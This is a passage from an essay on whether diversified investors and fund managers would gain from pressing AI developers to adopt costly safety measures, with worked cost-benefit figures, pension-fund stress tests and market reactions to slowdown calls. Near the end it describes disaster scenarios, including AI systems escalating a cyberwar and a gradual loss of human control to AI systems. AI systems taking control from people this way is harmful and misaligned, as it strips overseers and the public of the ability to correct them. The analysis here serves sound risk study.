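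Similar bodies exist for other risks. ICCR (2025), a coalition of faith-based and other socially minded investors, has written a guide urging asset owners to refocus their managers on risks that affect the whole portfolio. Altiorem's *Systems-informed stewardship part III* (2026) recommends a United Nations-backed report that proposes engaging with whole sectors, policymakers and the asset managers themselves. Pressing a manager takes less effort than pressing every company it holds. But the ten funds in the example cast at most 5% of the votes, so they still depend on persuading the large managers.

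### Offending companies and politicians

A manager may also lose money by opposing a company. According to its annual report, BlackRock's clients include corporations and pension plans, so a company whose executives it criticises may also be a customer. If the illustrative manager lost one client with $1.3 billion, it would lose $650,000 a year, cancelling the entire gain from the safety measure. The risk of losing clients applies to votes as well as campaigns, and may explain some of the deference that Bebchuk and Hirst describe. The sum is hypothetical, and large AI developers are only a few of a manager's potential clients, but a manager known for confronting executives could worry other companies too.

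Political pressure can similarly discourage managers from acting. Kahan and Rock report that in November 2022 five Republican senators wrote to 51 law firms about possible antitrust violations by clients who had joined environmental and social initiatives. Managers of trillions of dollars have much to lose from hostile regulation. But political pressure can also encourage action. Tallarita (2023) suggests in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* that some managers may make climate promises to win favour with elected officials, or to attract clients who care about the climate but will not check the results.

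Pension funds and sovereign wealth funds that vote their own shares avoid much of this. They don't sell retirement plans to the companies they own, and they bear the full gain or loss on their shares instead of earning a fee. A fund that owns 1% of every company would gain $210 million from the illustrative measure. According to Tallarita, the head of Japan's Government Pension Fund said in 2017 that its returns depended mainly on the whole market, and that it would hire social and environmental experts to try to improve those returns.

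Kahan and Rock warn that even these institutions are run by employees, who don't personally receive the gain. Public pension funds also answer to politicians. Owners that hire a manager can try to change its behaviour from outside. In December 2021 the Shareholder Commons, a non-profit group, submitted a proposal for BlackRock's own shareholder meeting, asking the firm to put the value of clients' whole portfolios ahead of the value of individual companies. Because BlackRock is itself a listed company, the group could use the proposal to try to influence how it votes at thousands of others.

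### Tallarita's case against even a loyal manager

Tallarita sets aside the conflict over fees and assumes that managers generally serve their clients. He still expects them to do little about climate change, for three reasons.

Index funds reach only part of the economy. Listed companies produced just over a quarter of American GDP in 2019, and many of them have an owner who can resist other shareholders. Tallarita examined 253 coal, oil and gas companies in a global index. Among those outside the United States, Canada and Britain, companies where insiders held more than 20% of the shares made up 94% of market value. American oil companies are much more open to outside pressure, since 88% of their value was in companies where no insider held even 5%. In AI, the American developers are the difficult cases because founders control several of them. A later section examines what other shareholders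 can do there.

He also argues that a fund bears only a fraction of the damage, because it does not bear losses that fall on people rather than on large companies. The 30 largest BlackRock exchange-traded funds earn 8% of their underlying revenue in India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, where 52% of the world's people live. Investors also discount the future heavily. If a measure would prevent $1 trillion of climate damage in 2100, a fund that owned 1% of the economy and discounted at 2% a year would pay about $2 billion for it in 2023. At a discount rate of 7%, which is usual for the stock market, it would pay no more than $55 million.

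This last objection is much weaker for AI. If the disaster were ten years away instead of 77, the fund discounting at 7% would still pay over 60% of what it would pay at 2%. The other objections also apply to AI. A later section considers how far an AI disaster would spare listed companies while hurting everyone else.

Tallarita's remaining argument is that different funds under one manager have different interests. He took the twenty Big Three index funds with the largest stakes in Exxon and imagined an emissions cut that costs oil companies $1 trillion and is worth $1.2 trillion to all other companies. State Street's S&P 500 fund, with $411.5 billion in assets, would gain $2.6 billion. Its energy fund, with $25.3 billion, would lose $4.2 billion. The cost falls on about 300 oil companies, while more than 11,000 others share the benefit, so a small specialised fund can lose more than a huge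 general one gains. State Street's funds in the simulation would lose money overall, although the market would gain $200 billion.

The result depends on the assumptions. When Tallarita assumed that large companies benefit less than proportionally to their size, most of the twenty funds lost money, including many broad ones.

### One manager with two kinds of client

American law requires a manager to run each mutual fund for that fund's own investors. The manager may not harm one fund to benefit another, even if the second gains more than the first loses. Trust law is at least as strict. Kahan and Rock note that trustees of American private-sector pension plans must act solely in the interest of the plan's members.

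The same conflict would arise over AI. Suppose one manager runs two $100 billion funds, one that holds the whole market and another that specialises in technology and has 30% of its money in the $3 trillion developer. Everything in both funds would fall by 20% in a disaster. The illustrative safety measure would affect them as follows:

| | Whole-market fund | Technology fund |
|---|---|---|
| Share of money in the developer | 2.3% | 30% |
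| Share of the measure's cost | $4 million | $50 million |
| Expected losses avoided | $20 million | $20 million |
| Net effect | +$16 million | −$30 million |

With these figures, any fund with more than 12% of its money in the developer loses from the measure. The manager's duty to the technology fund's investors is to vote against it, and its duty to the others is to vote in favour.

Managers usually apply one house policy across their funds, which Condon sees as helpful because it can favour the combined portfolio and is unlikely to face a legal challenge. When she wrote, the US Securities and Exchange Commission had brought only one case over conflicted voting by a manager, in 2009. Tallarita replies that customers can punish a manager without going to court. If a manager openly pushed energy companies to lose money, investors in its energy funds could leave, and a competitor could promise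 to put their interests first. He adds in *Fiduciary Deadlock* that managers' duties to fund investors also conflict with the duties that company directors owe their own shareholders.

Kahan and Rock expect managers to leave contested votes to the individual funds, which would satisfy the law but weaken the manager's influence. The loss would be smaller if the manager's broad funds held most of its shares in a developer, because most of its votes would still favor caution.

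Pass-through voting goes further by letting clients choose a voting policy. A pension fund in a whole-market index fund could then support the safety measure while an investor in the technology fund opposed it, without the manager betraying either. It would also keep the manager's worries about losing corporate business from influencing clients' votes. US senators have proposed the INDEX Act, which would require index funds to vote as their investors instruct.

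Pass-through voting works best for institutions, which have taken up BlackRock's scheme more readily than individual savers have. Someone with $100,000 in a whole-market fund would gain about $16 from the illustrative measure, too little to justify an evening spent reading about AI safety, and few savers could expect their votes to decide anything. Pass-through voting reduces the conflict between clients but makes free riding worse, because it replaces one large voter with thousands of small ones. It also takes away votes that might have given a manager more influence in private meetings with executives.

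### Whether clients would want the trade-off

Some diversified clients might not want even a perfectly loyal manager to press for costly measures. Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, doubts that investors would see a net gain given the practical obstacles, and points out that they have other ways to deal with harm their companies do to one another.

One such obstacle is the response of competitors, which Condon's estimate leaves out. Kahan and Rock show that the size of this response depends on how Exxon cuts its emissions. If Exxon sold oil fields, the buyer would probably keep pumping. If it left oil in the ground, other producers might replace about half of it, by one estimate they cite, and that would be enough to wipe out Condon's $3.4 billion gain for BlackRock. Exxon could instead install energy-efficient windows, which would cost it money without giving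 competitors any new business.

AI safety measures differ in the same way. If a developer delays a release, its competitors have time to win customers, and some of the risk moves to them. Competitors gain much less if the developer spends the same money protecting its models from theft. A manager that wanted to protect its clients' portfolios would have a stronger case for security spending than for a delay by one developer alone.

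Kahan and Rock think managers have a clear reason to support measures that cost a company little or nothing, since managers need to know only that the effect on other companies is good, not how large it is. But Kahan and Rock expect little from such support because cheap measures are usually less effective.

### How to tell whether the owner's interest reaches the vote

A manager's support for a cheap safety report would reveal little about its motives, because a manager might back one only for the sake of the developer's profits or to please clients. A better test would be a measure that costs the developer much more than it saves. If a manager supported such a measure in its whole-market funds but opposed it in funds with large stakes in the developer, the most likely explanation would be that it was voting in each portfolio's interest. A manager that simply liked safety or wanted good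 publicity would have no reason to split its votes.

Comparing how fund managers and asset owners vote would help show whether managers are the problem. If pension funds that vote their own shares supported costly AI safety proposals while the Big Three opposed them at the same meetings, the managers would seem to be failing to act on the owners' interest. If the pension funds also voted no, the cause would be something else, perhaps that owners doubt the measures or expect to gain more from fast AI. A later section examines how both groups have voted.

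Such comparisons can mislead because institutions also follow local opinion. Tallarita cites a study by Alexander Dyck and colleagues, who found that European institutional investors improved companies' environmental scores and American ones did not. This suggests that social norms explain the difference more than portfolios do. A cleaner comparison is between the institutions in BlackRock's pass-through scheme and the clients who leave the vote to BlackRock, since both hold the same funds.

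Fund managers' public statements are a poor guide to their motives. In 2023, Kahan and Rock could not identify a single campaign that had openly asked a company to sacrifice its own value for its shareholders' other holdings. But they also expect any manager with this aim to present it as good for the company, so the lack of open campaigns does not prove that no manager has that aim. Motives are harder to disguise in the votes of individual funds under the same manager.

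## The case that the same owners gain more from faster AI

An index fund loses money when an AI system damages airlines and banks, but it also makes money when AI helps them cut costs. The reasoning about externalities applies to both effects. Those who think diversified owners should want faster AI accept that these owners bear much of the harm, but claim they receive even more of the benefit. If that is right, a manager that votes against costly safety measures may be serving its clients well, whatever its motives.

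### Benefits to the rest of the portfolio

A developer that delays a release gives up its own sales. A universal owner gives up its share of those sales, and also its share of what the release would have earned for other companies, such as chip makers, the utilities that power data centres, and any business that would have used the product to save money. Let g be the value these other listed companies lose, after subtracting whatever competing developers gain from the delay. The owner should then favour a safety measure only if

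c + g < d × L.

Counting g can make a universal owner less cautious than the developer. In the illustrative figures, cutting the probability of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points saves listed companies $26 billion in expected losses, including $0.6 billion for the developer. Suppose six months of testing would achieve this at a cost to the developer of $0.5 billion. The developer would test out of self-interest. But if the delay cost other listed companies $30 billion, shareholders as a whole would end up $4.5 billion worse off, and a diversified owner would want the developer to release at once.

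The argument applies only to measures that slow AI down. Protecting models from theft, for example, doesn't delay releases, so g is close to zero. An owner could therefore oppose a pause and still support a good deal of safety spending.

A portfolio's returns leave out some of AI's benefits, as they do some of its harms. If an AI system helps find a better drug, the fund receives part of the drug company's profit, but its returns don't include the value of the extra years patients live. The size of g depends on how much of the gain listed companies keep after competition passes some of it on to customers.

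### How much of the market depends on AI

AI-linked companies make up more than a third of the S&P 500's value, according to *Veliki mirovinski fondovi smanjuju izloženost američkim dionicama*, the Croatian business magazine Lider's account of a Financial Times investigation. The global figure is lower. Portfolio.hu's *Kimondta a felügyelet* (2026) reported in late November that eight companies (Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta and Tesla) made up about 25% of MSCI World, an index of shares in developed countries.

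These counts depend on which companies count as AI-linked. Apple and Tesla depend less on AI than Nvidia does, while the group of eight leaves out the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC and every utility that sells power to data centres. Norges Bank, Norway's central bank and the manager of its sovereign wealth fund, points out in *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026) that investors also pay more for companies outside the technology sector because they expect them to benefit from AI. A narrower count gives a smaller number. Nest, the largest British workplace pension scheme, had about 11% of its £68.4 billion in the shares and bonds of eleven chip and data-centre companies in June, Portfolio.hu reported.

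Large investors have also chosen to invest more in AI. Nuveen, an American asset manager, surveyed 800 institutions in 30 countries for its EQuilibrium Global Institutional Investor Survey, published in February 2026. IREI's *AI now dominant factor in investment decision making* reported that 96% said they were actively investing in AI-related opportunities, and three-quarters expected AI to increase productivity profoundly over the next decade. The institutions manage more than $17 trillion, according to *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a brief from Majority Action, an American shareholder campaign group.

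The 96% is weaker evidence than it looks because the category covers cloud infrastructure, chips and energy production as well as AI models, so an institution could be counted without having any view on how fast AI should advance. The productivity answer is more useful because it shows that most of these institutions expect g to be large.

### What a slowdown would have to cost

Suppose, as a further illustration, that AI-linked shares make up a quarter of the $130 trillion market, or $32.5 trillion. The $26 billion gain from the safety measure is 0.08% of that. A slowdown that lowered the value of AI-linked shares by 0.08% would cancel the gain, even if it cost nothing elsewhere. Share prices often move by more than that in a day for no obvious reason, so nobody could confirm from market data that the slowdown had cost less than the gain.

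If the slowdown cut the probability of a disaster by one percentage point, ten times as much, the owner would gain $260 billion and could accept a 0.8% fall in the value of AI-linked shares. An investor who thinks the probability is only 1% would have to eliminate the risk to gain that much, so they should never give up more than 0.8% of the value of those shares for safety. Someone who puts the probability at 10%, and thinks a slowdown would halve it, should accept a fall of 4%.

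The limit also depends on the fund. If a fund has a fraction w of its money in AI-linked shares and would lose 20% of its value in the disaster, the largest fall it should accept in those shares is 0.2 × d ÷ w. The table gives some results, assuming the slowdown doesn't change the value of other shares.

| Share of the fund in AI-linked companies | Probability cut by 0.1 points | Cut by 1 point | Cut by 5 points |
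|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.16% | 1.6% | 8% |
| 25% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 4% |
| 33% | 0.06% | 0.6% | 3% |

As AI companies grow, they make up a larger share of index funds' holdings, so the funds have less reason to accept a slowdown, even though the danger may be growing too. The funds' stakes also become more valuable, but the fraction of each company they own does not rise, so they gain no extra votes.

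### How investors reacted to calls for a slower pace

Share prices in September 2026 gave some indication of what investors thought an AI slowdown would cost. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their systems more slowly and accept outside evaluators. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. When markets opened the following Monday, the AI chipmaker Broadcom fell 4.8%, and the fund manager Gene Munster counted several large AI stocks down 4% to 8%, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026).

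If the $32.5 trillion of AI-linked shares in the illustrative market fell by 4%, their owners would lose $1.3 trillion. To make up for that, a slowdown would have to lower the probability of a disaster by five percentage points, or by ten if the shares fell by 8%.

Several things complicate this comparison. Munster was describing some of the hardest-hit companies, and a quarter of the market may not have fallen as far. Investors were also expecting the US central bank to raise interest rates that week, which tends to hurt the same shares. On the other hand, prices would probably have fallen further if investors had expected a real slowdown. Few did, and Munster compared the proposal to driving at 195 miles an hour instead of 200.

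The reaction of AI shares alone also overstates the loss to a diversified owner, who holds the companies that gained as well. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against cyberattacks, rose by nearly 14% on the Monday. Other shares had also offset a fall in chip shares over the previous three months, though the cause was different. Between the Nasdaq-100's record in June and the weekend of the essay, American chip shares fell 14%, while the S&P 500 and MSCI's global share index each rose about 0.6%, according to Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama (2026), in *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact*. The whole market's response to a slowdown that investors believed in would be a better measure of the owner's interest, because it would include the benefit of a lower risk of disaster, at least as far as investors had thought about it.

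There is little sign that they had. In *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, Invesco, a large asset manager, names two questions that matter for markets: how fast AI capabilities will develop and feed into economic growth, and how much computing power the industry will need. The note cites the year's safety incidents as the reason for the debate, but does not discuss whether a slower pace would make a disaster less likely or what that would be worth to Invesco's clients. Invesco concluded that the calls for restraint were another "air pocket" for AI shares. The firm may consider safety elsewhere, such as in its voting policy. But working through the condition above requires an estimate of d × L, and the note covers only the other side of the condition.

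### Why some pension funds hold fewer US shares

Several large pension funds have reduced their exposure to American technology companies, and the reasons they give are about price rather than AI disasters. According to Lider, Australian Retirement Trust, which manages about $260 billion, cut its US holdings this year to below their share of MSCI World. Its portfolio manager Jimmy Louca does not expect a crash like the one after the dot-com boom, but thinks that AI shares are expensive and that prices already reflect much of the good news. La Caisse, a Canadian fund with about $388 billion, is buying more outside the largest technology companies. Its head of liquid markets, Vincent Delisle, calls AI risk one of the most important factors in how it allocates its share portfolio, by which he means the risk that company profits will grow more slowly than investors expect.

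The People's Pension in Britain has 49% of its main global share portfolio in the US, down from 53% at the end of 2025. American companies make up about 64% of MSCI ACWI, an index of developed and emerging markets. Dan Mikulskis, the pension's chief investment officer, worries about a feedback loop. When a company's share price rises, its weight in the index rises too, and funds that track the index put more of each new contribution into that company.

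Selling American shares protects a pension fund against a fall in their price but does nothing to prevent a disaster. It does change the fund's interest slightly, because a fund with fewer AI-linked holdings should accept a larger fall in their price in exchange for the illustrative measure. If those holdings fell from 25% to 19% of its portfolio, in line with the People's Pension's lower US weight, the price fall it should accept would rise from 0.08% to about 0.1%.

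According to Portfolio.hu, several asset managers complained to Britain's financial regulator that pension funds had dismissed them for holding too few US technology shares and missing the gains. A manager who has lost clients this way has a strong personal reason to hold AI shares, and probably little wish to campaign for anything that would lower their price.

### What regulators and funds test for

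On 22 October 2026 Britain's Pensions Regulator warned that workplace pension schemes might have "hidden exposure" to AI, according to Professional Pensions' *TPR publishes guidance to help guard against 'hidden' AI portfolio exposure* (2026). *UK Pensions* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that the regulator expects trustees, the people legally responsible for a scheme, to ask their advisers to find direct and indirect exposure to AI across the whole portfolio, test how it would cope with a severe but plausible fall in AI-related assets, and review whether their index funds are becoming more concentrated. The regulator also expects trustees to prepare to explain a fall to members, so that savers do not panic and make poor decisions.

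The regulator describes three possible triggers for such a fall, according to Arab48's *بريطانيا تطالب بفحص محافظ التقاعد الاستثمارية* (2026): companies adopt AI more slowly than investors expect, governments regulate it more tightly, or the industry builds more than customers need. The list includes tighter regulation but not an accident caused by an AI system, so a trustee who follows the guidance will record a strict safety law as a possible loss and record nothing for the disasters the law might prevent. The regulator did not tell schemes to sell. Its purpose was to protect pensions from a price fall, which is a reasonable concern given that the Nasdaq-100 dropped 20% in November before it rebounded.

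Norway's sovereign wealth fund has run a similar test for two years. In the 2024 version, regulation, technical setbacks or shortages kept AI investments from earning a profit, and the fund lost 18%, according to Investment News NZ's *Norwegian giant pension fund models fall of sky high returns*. The next version, in Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing*, is harsher. AI spending fails to raise productivity, investors expect lower profits and demand a higher return for holding shares, and the trouble spreads as lenders pull back. On the portfolio the fund held at the end of 2025, shares lose 53%, bonds gain 10% because central banks cut interest rates, and the whole fund loses 35%, or 7.4 trillion kroner.

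The fall in shares in the Norwegian test is more than twice as large as in the illustrative disaster. This gives advocates of faster AI another argument. If a safety measure lowered the probability of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points but raised the probability of a crash like this one by 0.04 points, a fund that held only shares would lose slightly more than it gained. However, this crash happens because AI turns out to be less useful than investors hoped. A slowdown would then sacrifice little, because there would be few gains to delay. Prices would fall sooner or later anyway, and most of what a long-term owner lost would be overvaluation.

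The test does not cover an AI disaster, and the fund's method for choosing scenarios would tend to exclude one. The fund considers an event's likelihood as well as its potential damage, so it leaves out some scenarios with "catastrophic impact but very low probability." It does include a physical disaster, an extreme weather scenario in which simultaneous crop failures in two major growing regions raise food prices around the world and the fund loses 20%. Its analysts could build an AI accident scenario in much the same way.

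In August, the fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, said it was "not totally improbable" that the fund could disappear, and named nuclear war and biological terrorism among the threats (Bicer, 2026, *Norway's $2T sovereign wealth fund could 'disappear' amid global crisis*). AI came up as a bubble that might help cause a depression if it burst. Norges Bank also has unpublished scenarios for unlikely geopolitical events, so its staff may have considered more than these documents show.

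Norges Bank recommended accepting the price risk rather than capping the weight of any company or sector in the fund's index. Its reasons were that a cap could make the fund miss the companies with the best prospects, and that lower caps have consistently produced lower returns since 1994. An owner that will not reduce its exposure to AI shares has a strong interest in their value. That interest could lead it to try to prevent a disaster that would destroy the value, or to oppose restrictions that would reduce it.

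### Whether a slower pace postpones the gains or loses them

The best reply to the case for speed is that a slowdown can delay the gains from AI without destroying them, since companies still get to use a useful system that arrives a year late. Billy Leung, an investment strategist at Global X, told Burgess and colleagues that a slower pace would give companies more time to earn money from the data centres they are already building. Invesco similarly expects existing models to raise productivity as they become cheaper, even if the most advanced ones improve more slowly.

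A delay still has a cost because investors prefer money sooner. Suppose that the gains listed companies have yet to receive from AI are worth $10 trillion today, another illustrative figure. At a discount rate of 7% a year, delaying all of them by six months would reduce their value by about 3.3%, or $330 billion. That is almost thirteen times the $26 billion gain from cutting the probability of a disaster by 0.1 points. The owner should accept a delay of up to about two weeks for that gain. If the delay cut the probability by a full point, the owner should accept up to between four and five months.

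These limits rise if a disaster would also end the gains from AI. The illustrative disaster takes 20% from every company, but an AI accident might hit AI companies much harder, for instance because governments shut their systems down afterwards. In an extreme case, AI-linked shares would become worthless and all others would fall by 20%, doubling the total loss from $26 trillion to $52 trillion. The owner should then accept a delay of about four weeks for a 0.1-point cut in the risk, or more than nine months for a one-point cut. Even then, a long pause is worthwhile for the owner only if it makes a disaster a good deal less likely.

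A slowdown may also lose profits permanently instead of postponing them. If only some developers slow down, competitors may take their customers for good. A fund that owns those competitors is largely protected, but it would lose if the customers went to a company outside the stock market, such as DeepSeek. China's government rejected Amodei's proposal, according to NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*, so an American slowdown might send customers to such companies.

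Investors disagree about how much AI companies' present value depends on the pace of AI development. Charu Chanana, a strategist at Saxo Markets, told Burgess and colleagues that technology share prices assume relentless improvement in the models. If she is right, a slowdown would cost owners much more than the interest lost on delayed profits. The accounts of companies that sell AI could help settle the question. If most of their growth comes from customers using existing models, the gains would largely survive a slowdown. If it comes mainly from developers buying chips to train the next model, a slowdown would hurt chip makers immediately.

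The other decisive number is how much a slower pace would reduce the probability of disaster, which cannot be read from share prices or company accounts. It depends on what developers do with the extra time. A six-month delay could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars to a diversified owner if outside evaluators used it to find and fix dangerous behaviour. If developers simply released later, the delay would cost the same and might save nothing. An owner who is unsure whether a delay is worthwhile overall could still press for better testing during it, since that raises d without raising g.

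## How much of a disaster's cost reaches an investment portfolio

The condition for favouring a safety measure is c + g < d × L, where L is the loss to listed companies ($26 trillion in the illustrative figures). Deaths, lost wages and ruined small businesses count towards L only if they reduce the profits of listed companies or change what investors will pay for those profits. An index fund can therefore have much more reason to prevent one disaster than another that kills the same number of people.

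### How damage lowers share prices

A share's price depends on the profits investors expect and the return they demand for waiting and bearing risk. A disaster can reduce profits by destroying equipment and data, keeping workers at home, or leaving customers too poor or frightened to spend. Fear can cause much of the loss. *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017) cites a World Bank estimate that an influenza pandemic as severe as that of 1918 might cut world output by about 5%, and that people's efforts to avoid infection would cause about 60% of the fall.

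Temporary losses have a limited effect on share prices because most of a company's value lies in later years. At the end of September 2026, shares in the MSCI ACWI index cost about 16 times the profits expected for the coming year, according to MSCI (2026). If a disaster wiped out one year's profits at every company and profits then returned to normal, the shares should lose about 6% of their value. The 20% fall in the illustrative disaster would require the loss of more than three years' profits, or some permanent damage.

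Interest rates can affect share prices as much as profits do. A standard formula values a share by dividing next year's payout by the gap between the return investors demand and the rate at which payouts grow. If investors demand 7% and payouts grow by 3%, the share is worth 25 times the payout. Suppose governments borrow heavily after a disaster and the demanded return rises to 8%. The share is then worth 20 times the payout, a 20% fall even if profits are undamaged. If central banks instead push the return down to 6%, the share is worth 33 times the payout, which would offset a 25% fall in payouts.

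New regulation and lawsuits can also lower profits, and investors seem to pay attention to policy. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, collected 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles on AI risks from 2016 to 2025 and sorted their topics using a list of seven kinds of harm, which produced usable measures for four: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Shen tested whether shares that respond more strongly to each kind of news earn different returns.

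Only news about misinformation had a reliable effect on returns. The shares most sensitive to it earned about half a percentage point a month more than the least sensitive, after adjustment for standard risk factors. But this measure peaked mainly around events such as the European Union's AI Act and American executive orders, so Shen interprets it as a sign of how clear AI policy is. News about malicious use had no reliable effect, and the articles yielded no measure for severe AI failures. This does not prove that investors ignore accidents, because Shen compares companies with one another and would not detect a danger that threatened all of them equally.

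### Losses that stay outside the portfolio

Economists estimate how much people value their own safety from what they would pay for a slightly lower risk of dying, or the extra wages they accept for a slightly higher one. Fan and colleagues add this value to lost income to estimate the cost of influenza pandemics. Lost income makes up about half of the total in a mild pandemic and only about 15% in a severe one. A portfolio bears at most part of the lost income, so on these estimates it bears a smaller share of the total cost in deadlier pandemics. This pattern might not hold for a pandemic that stopped food or power supplies.

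*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points out that many of AI's costs fall on people who do not share in its gains. In Ohio, the utility AEP told households to expect their electricity bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. AEP's parent company is in the S&P 500, so the households' extra payments are revenue for a company that most American index funds own.

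Index portfolios also miss some of a disaster's cost because they leave out many countries. MSCI ACWI covers large and medium-sized companies in 47 countries, only two of them in Africa (Egypt and South Africa). Fan and colleagues cite an extremely severe influenza scenario in which the world loses more than 12% of its income and lower-income countries lose more than half of theirs. Some index companies sell in those countries, but judging by Tallarita's revenue figures, such sales are probably a small part of the total.

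Investors also discount harm to later generations, as they do distant climate damage. An AI disaster that weakened democratic government for a century would greatly harm future citizens, but most of that harm would barely affect share prices, even if investors foresaw it.

### Share prices and deaths after 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic's effect on shareholders can be compared with its effect on everyone. *How the 2020 global share slump and recovery ranks in history* (Lamont, 2020) reports that world share prices fell 34% in early 2020, the fastest crash in at least 48 years of daily records. The companies in MSCI's world index lost $18 trillion in just over a month (*A markets journal of the plague year*). By 23 August, shares had recovered the whole loss.

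Most of the excess deaths from the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and 2021 came after share prices had passed their pre-pandemic peak. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) estimates excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the pandemic, at 4.47 million in 2020 and 10.36 million in 2021. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* puts them at 5.89 million in 2020 and 9.97 million in 2021. The MSCI ACWI global share index returned 16% in 2020 and 19% in 2021, including dividends.

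The longer record is similar. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) puts excess deaths from 2020 to 2023 at 22.1 million. The index returned 37% over the same four years, or a little over 8% a year, slightly more than its average of 7.4% since the end of 2000. That includes an 18% fall in 2022, when central banks were raising interest rates to control inflation. Part of that fall may have been a delayed cost of the pandemic, and shares might have risen further over the four years if the pandemic had not happened. Even so, the four-year return alone gives no sign of a disaster on that scale.

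Putting a money value on those deaths gives a very different result. *Global health 2050*, the report of a commission set up by the medical journal The Lancet, estimates the welfare loss from excess deaths up to May 2023 at 39% of the world's income in 2019. It puts the loss at 42% of national income in the United States, 58% in India and 113% in Russia.

The deaths were also concentrated in countries with little weight in the index. Msemburi and colleagues attribute 4.74 million of the excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 to India, nearly a third of the world total. India's weight in MSCI ACWI is below Canada's 2.9%. The United States, which makes up 64% of the index, had about 6% of the deaths. Middle-income countries had 81% of the deaths and high-income countries had 15%, according to Global Issues' *Nearly 15 million deaths directly or indirectly linked to COVID-19* (2022).

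Lamont credits the recovery to unprecedented support from governments and central banks. Governments guaranteed company loans and paid the wages of staff who could not work, which protected shareholders as well as workers and left the public to pay much of the cost. The US stock market also depended heavily on Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Google, without which it would have been down for the year as of late 2020, when Lamont wrote.

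An AI disaster might not follow this course, because the big technology companies that supported the market in 2020 could be at fault, or governments could shut them down afterwards. Stocks have also fallen much further when the financial system was damaged. MSCI ACWI lost 58% between October 2007 and March 2009, during a crisis that killed few people directly. An index fund would probably lose more from an accident that stops banks from lending than from one that kills people while companies keep operating.

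### 100 million deaths in the illustrative disaster

Suppose the illustrative disaster, which costs shareholders $26 trillion, also kills 100 million people, about 1.2% of the world's population. At an assumed $1 million per death, the deaths add $100 trillion, bringing the total cost to $126 trillion. Portfolios bear about a fifth of this. Including the losses of unlisted businesses would lower that fraction.

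The assumed $1 million per death is not especially high. Fan and colleagues estimate that influenza pandemics kill 720,000 people a year, averaging rare severe outbreaks over time, and cost about $500 billion a year, including about $80 billion in lost income. The remaining $420 billion works out to roughly $580,000 per death in 2013 dollars. Values based on the incomes of rich countries are much higher. At $5 million per death, only about 5% of the disaster's cost would reach portfolios.

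A measure that cuts the probability of this disaster by 0.1 percentage points is worth $126 billion to the world but only $26 billion to a diversified owner. If the measure costs $50 billion, the diversified owner and the developer should both oppose it, although the world would be better off with it. If it costs $5 billion, as assumed earlier, a disaster that caused a lasting fall of about 4% in world share prices would be enough to make the measure worthwhile for the owner. The owner can therefore have a reason to act without bearing most of a disaster's cost. The experience of 2020 is a problem for this argument because it is hard to find a lasting loss of even 4% in the index.

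Expert forecasts of AI catastrophe do not show how much of the cost would reach a portfolio. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are. They put the chance at 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons.

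On their scale, catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the illustrative stock market, so an investor cannot multiply the experts' probabilities by $26 trillion. The scale also puts 1 million deaths on the same level as $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

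### A cyberattack, a pandemic and a gradual loss of control

The fraction of the cost that reaches shareholders depends on the kind of AI disaster. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes several kinds. AI systems could escalate a cyberwar before people had time to intervene, or help terrorists create a pathogen deadlier than any natural one. Companies and governments might also hand control to AI systems step by step because their competitors are doing the same. The figures in this table are invented to show how the fraction would differ among these three.

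| Disaster | Change in the value of listed companies | Loss to everyone else | Fraction of the cost that reaches shareholders | Value to shareholders of cutting the probability by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | −$3 trillion | $3.1 trillion | 49% | $3 billion |
| Engineered pandemic | −$26 trillion | $100 trillion | 21% | $26 billion |
| Gradual loss of control | +$13 trillion | $50 trillion | None | −$13 billion |

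Most of the cyberattack's cost is commercial, because power cuts and failed payments stop companies from trading. The 100,000 deaths assumed in the example add only $0.1 trillion, at $1 million each. Shareholders bear about half of the total cost, the highest fraction in the table. They would still pay more to prevent the pandemic, because its total cost is much larger.

In the third case, AI systems make more and more decisions, and people gradually lose the ability to regain control. Workers lose income and voters lose influence, but companies that rely on the systems remain profitable. An investor who cared only about wealth would vote against even a free safeguard, because it would prevent a rise in share prices. Universal ownership gives no protection against this kind of disaster, and it could make investors less willing to prevent it.

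Some investors may already hold AI shares partly as insurance against being displaced by AI. According to *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), demand for this insurance helps explain why AI shares cost more than others. The insurance is incomplete because founders and early investors hold much of the relevant equity. The paper suggests that some calls to slow AI development may arise because investors cannot fully insure themselves. If so, listing more AI developers on stock markets would give ordinary investors better insurance and might make them less inclined to support a slowdown.

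But profits might not stay high. Faivre and Cen cite work by Falk and Tsoukalas, who argue that companies ignore the consumer spending lost when they replace workers with AI. If millions of displaced workers bought less, the loss would spread through a universal owner's portfolio and give the owner a reason to object. Shareholders also rely on courts and governments to enforce their claims. If people lost control of those institutions, shares might become worthless, but prices would not reflect that until investors saw it coming.

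### Serving the beneficiaries' welfare

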